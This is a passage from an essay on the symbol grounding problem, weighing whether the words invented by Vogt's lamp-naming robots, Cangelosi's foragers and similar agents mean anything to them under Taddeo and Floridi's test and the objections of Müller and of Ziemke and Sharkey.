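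This is a good objection to the definition. Vogt can call the category M-70 a meaning, but that does not show that it means anything to the robot. If it does, it must be because of how the robot acquired the category and how it uses it.

Taddeo and Floridi also argue that the guessing game cannot ground words because it assumes the robots have already grounded them. They compare it to adding more people who are trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The comparison is unfair, because the robots had sensor readings from lamps and formed their categories during the same games. Words also let the robots connect different views of a lamp, which categorising alone could not do, and a second person with the same dictionary would contribute nothing comparable. For example, by using "tyfo" for both M-70 and M-24, a robot connected two views of L1 that the discrimination game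 had left unconnected.

### What the designers supplied

Vogt gave his robots sensors, a formula for processing the readings, a script for the games and a signal of success, but no words or categories. Taddeo and Floridi's test gives a different result for each of the four things he gave them.

The robots' sensors seem acceptable, since an agent is allowed to have ways of perceiving. But Vogt mounted them at the same heights as the lamps, which made the lamps easier to tell apart. Taddeo and Floridi object to built-in biases of this kind even in neural networks that learn without a teacher, so the layout probably fails their standard. The robots did not need the matching heights to form categories, though, since they could still tell the lamps apart when Vogt moved the lamps closer together in height.

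The feature formula is a harder case because it removes most of the effect of distance. Vogt had decided in advance that a lamp should count as much the same thing from near and far, although the difference could matter a great deal to an animal looking for warmth. He suggested that ways of extracting features could evolve or develop during an agent's life, and cited experiments by his colleagues in which they did.

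The robots invented the names, but Vogt had given them the practice of naming through the game script, which determined who spoke and that each word was about one of the things in view. Taddeo and Floridi allow an agent to have procedures, so the script might meet their standard. But without the script, "tyfo" would just be a string stored beside four numbers.

The success signal is the clearest failure because the software that compared the robots' features contained a definition of "same lamp" before the robots had any categories, and used it to determine how their scores changed. Taddeo and Floridi criticise the learning system CLARION on similar grounds, because its programmer decided what counted as success and failure.

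Vogt's robots had to manage without this comparison only in the cross-situational learning (XSL) game, where they did no better than chance. Other experimenters have since reduced the need for outside help. In Taniguchi and colleagues' naming game, the hearer judges each word by its own perception, although software still ensures that both agents attend to the same object. In Steels's colour game, the speaker judged whether the hearer had pointed to the right sample. This improves on Vogt's arrangement, but Steels and his team still decided that agreement should raise the agents' scores.

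Cangelosi's work fails for other reasons. Taddeo and Floridi discuss a neural network that he built with Greco and Harnad, which learned to name simple shapes and then learned from word combinations that a square is symmetric. A trainer who already knew the right answers taught both this network and the imitator that learned GRAB. The 1998 foragers had no teacher, and nobody chose their signals. But Cangelosi and Parisi decided how much energy each mushroom was worth, and Taddeo and Floridi reject artificial evolution as a solution when a programmer sets the rule for who reproduces.

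Agents that run on language models fail more clearly than any of these. The ones that coined names for pictures of alien creatures started with a vision network trained on images with human captions.

### Whether a child would pass

One reply to Taddeo and Floridi is that every learner starts with something. At the workshop where Steels presented his argument, another researcher asked him what he considered innate, and he named basic equipment such as an associative memory and the ability to deal with sequences. A child starts with much more than this and learns from people who already know the language. Most children would fail to meet Taddeo and Floridi's rules, yet nobody doubts that children's words mean something to them.

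Taddeo and Floridi anticipate part of this reply. They say researchers can assume that people have a natural predisposition for language and a community of speakers to learn from, but cannot assume these for a machine when trying to explain how it came to have meanings. This is reasonable, because a child's predisposition needs an explanation too. But failing the test shows only that an experiment has not explained how meaning could arise from nothing. Its agents' words may still mean something to them.

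Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing could pass the test. A word has a meaning only if an agent can use it rightly or wrongly, and Müller thinks this requires the agent to have goals. If a designer builds in those goals or supplies them from outside, the agent fails the test.

Müller makes the same argument against a solution that Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. In their example, a simple machine follows a wall, and its symbols get their first meanings from the internal states that accompany its actions. They say the machine has no goals. Müller replies that it is then no different from a sunflower turning towards the sun, which they agree has no meanings, and that if it does have goals, it fails their test.

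Müller also thinks that the rules exclude meanings that develop over many generations, because each animal inherits part of what it needs. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that natural selection, unlike a genetic algorithm, has no programmer, and they include evolution in what a solution needs. But the verdict would then depend on an agent's history. Two robots with identical bodies and memories could receive different verdicts because a person had designed one and the other had evolved without a designer.

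The reply about children works well for sensors, memory and perhaps even the feature formula, since any learner needs some way to perceive and compare things. It defends the success signal less well, because a child who asks for a cup and gets it can drink, while Vogt's robots had no use for success beyond changing some scores in a computer's memory.

### Signs that matter to an agent

In *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) approach meaning through the work of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. His best-known example is the tick, which hangs from a branch until it detects butyric acid from a passing mammal, then lets go. When it hits the mammal's hair, it starts to move around, and when it feels warm skin, it bores in and drinks. The mammal gives off hundreds of other stimuli, but only these three are signs for the tick, because they are the ones it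 uses to find food.

Ziemke and Sharkey apply this idea to a robot that has to keep moving without hitting anything, in a room with boxes on the floor and pictures on the walls. A box can mean "obstacle" to the robot because it restricts the robot's movement. The pictures mean nothing to the robot because it cannot detect them or do anything with them. Similarly, chairs would mean nothing to a computer program that can produce sentences about them but cannot sit on one.

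Two robots that Grey Walter built around 1950, known as electronic "tortoises", had more at stake. They normally avoided bright light, but when their batteries ran low, they were attracted to the bright light of their hutch, where they could recharge. The light mattered to them because they would have stopped working without recharging.

Vogt's robots also ran on batteries and drove around among lights, but they gained nothing from the lights. Naming them correctly would not have kept a robot running any longer.

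Steels agrees that meaning requires some kind of importance. He writes that something is meaningful if it matters for survival, social relations or some other purpose, and gives the difference between edible and poisonous mushrooms as an example. He argues that language games can provide this importance because an agent has to distinguish the topic from other things to be understood. This explains why a difference between two colours matters within the game, but the agents had no further reason to talk about one colour sample instead of another.

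Steels also sets a stricter standard in the same chapter, where he says that grounding will be solved only when researchers understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose the meanings they find worth expressing. He illustrates this with a four-year-old's drawing of a double-decker bus. The conductor stands in the middle, and the windows get bigger towards the front, probably because the child liked to sit there. The colour game did not test whether agents could make choices like these.

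Among Vogt's and Cangelosi's agents, the foragers come closest to meeting the requirement. A forager that misread a signal could walk to a toadstool, lose energy and miss its chance to reproduce. However, the signal was useful only to the listener. Every forager also lived equally long no matter what it ate, and its energy affected only whether the program copied it.

In one respect, signals came closer to meaning something to the agents in Mirolli and Parisi's corridor simulation. In one version, a forager had to repeat a signal to itself on the way to the mushroom, so it had a use for the signals it produced. The later New Ties agents also ate and died, but Vogt and Divina had switched off evolution, so a better vocabulary could not spread by helping its users to reproduce.

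None of these experiments combined words, real things and a practical need to communicate about them. The foragers had a use for words, but their mushrooms were strings of bits. Vogt's robots named real lamps but had no use for the names, and Walter's tortoises had a use for a real light but no words.

Uexküll would have rejected even a robot that had all three. He argued that people assemble a machine from separate parts and give it rules, whereas an organism grows from a single cell and can repair itself according to rules of its own. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that robots can now develop their own ways of using signs, which people often cannot interpret. This weakens part of Uexküll's contrast. Vogt wrote the procedure that produced M-70 but did not choose the category. His robots still could not repair themselves.

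*On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (2002) considers whether signs could become meaningful to a humanoid robot that learned from its surroundings as an infant does. It concludes that humanoid robotics produces models of minds, not actual minds.

### Three problems instead of one

In 2011, Cangelosi responded to Steels's claim by dividing symbol grounding into three sub-problems:

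- how an agent can autonomously link symbols to things in the world or to its own internal states
- how it can autonomously create relationships between symbols, and so progress from labels to a full symbol system
- how a society of agents can autonomously develop a shared set of symbols

Cangelosi agreed with Steels that researchers had made a lot of progress on linking symbols to the world and on sharing them. But he did not think they had solved the problem of relationships between symbols at all.

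A label can work without any others, as when a forager learns to approach whenever it receives one particular signal. Words in a human language are also related to each other, which lets speakers combine them to say new things. Cangelosi thought that most existing models had hardly dealt with these relationships. A few, including his own simulation with two-word names, had produced limited forms of grammar, and others had started with grammatical categories built in.

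Vogt's later simulations support this assessment. His agents began to combine words, but he had built that ability into them. Cangelosi and Riga's imitator learned the relationship between GRAB and two words it already knew, but the experimenters had chosen that relationship.

The word "autonomously" appears in all three sub-problems, and much of the disagreement is about what it means. Cangelosi and Steels apply it to agents that form categories and words nobody chose for them. Taddeo and Floridi would not call an agent autonomous in the relevant sense if a programmer had decided what counts as success. The foragers and the Talking Heads met the looser standard but not the stricter one, so both sides could agree on everything the agents did and still disagree about whether the agents had grounded their words.

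Harnad, Steels and colleagues (2011) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Research Commentaries on Cangelosi's "Solutions and Open Challenges"*. The fifteen commentators included Parisi and Müller. In "The hard and easy grounding problems", Müller distinguished two problems, and he developed the distinction in his 2015 article. The easy problem is to explain what meaning allows people to do and to reproduce those abilities in machines. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes can give rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding something.

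Müller thinks Steels's robots address the easy problem but not the hard one. They model some of what language does, but, he says, a model of lactation does not produce milk. He still considers only the easy problem urgent, and suspects the hard one may not be a well-formed question.

This is close to Vogt's division between a technical problem and a philosophical one. But the easy problem includes the function of meaning, and agreeing on names for lamps covers only part of that function. Müller cites an objection from Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues that such systems lack the right kind of organisation because they have no desires or precarious life to maintain. If the objection is right, Vogt's robots did not fully solve even the easy problem, because the robots had nothing to gain from understanding each other.
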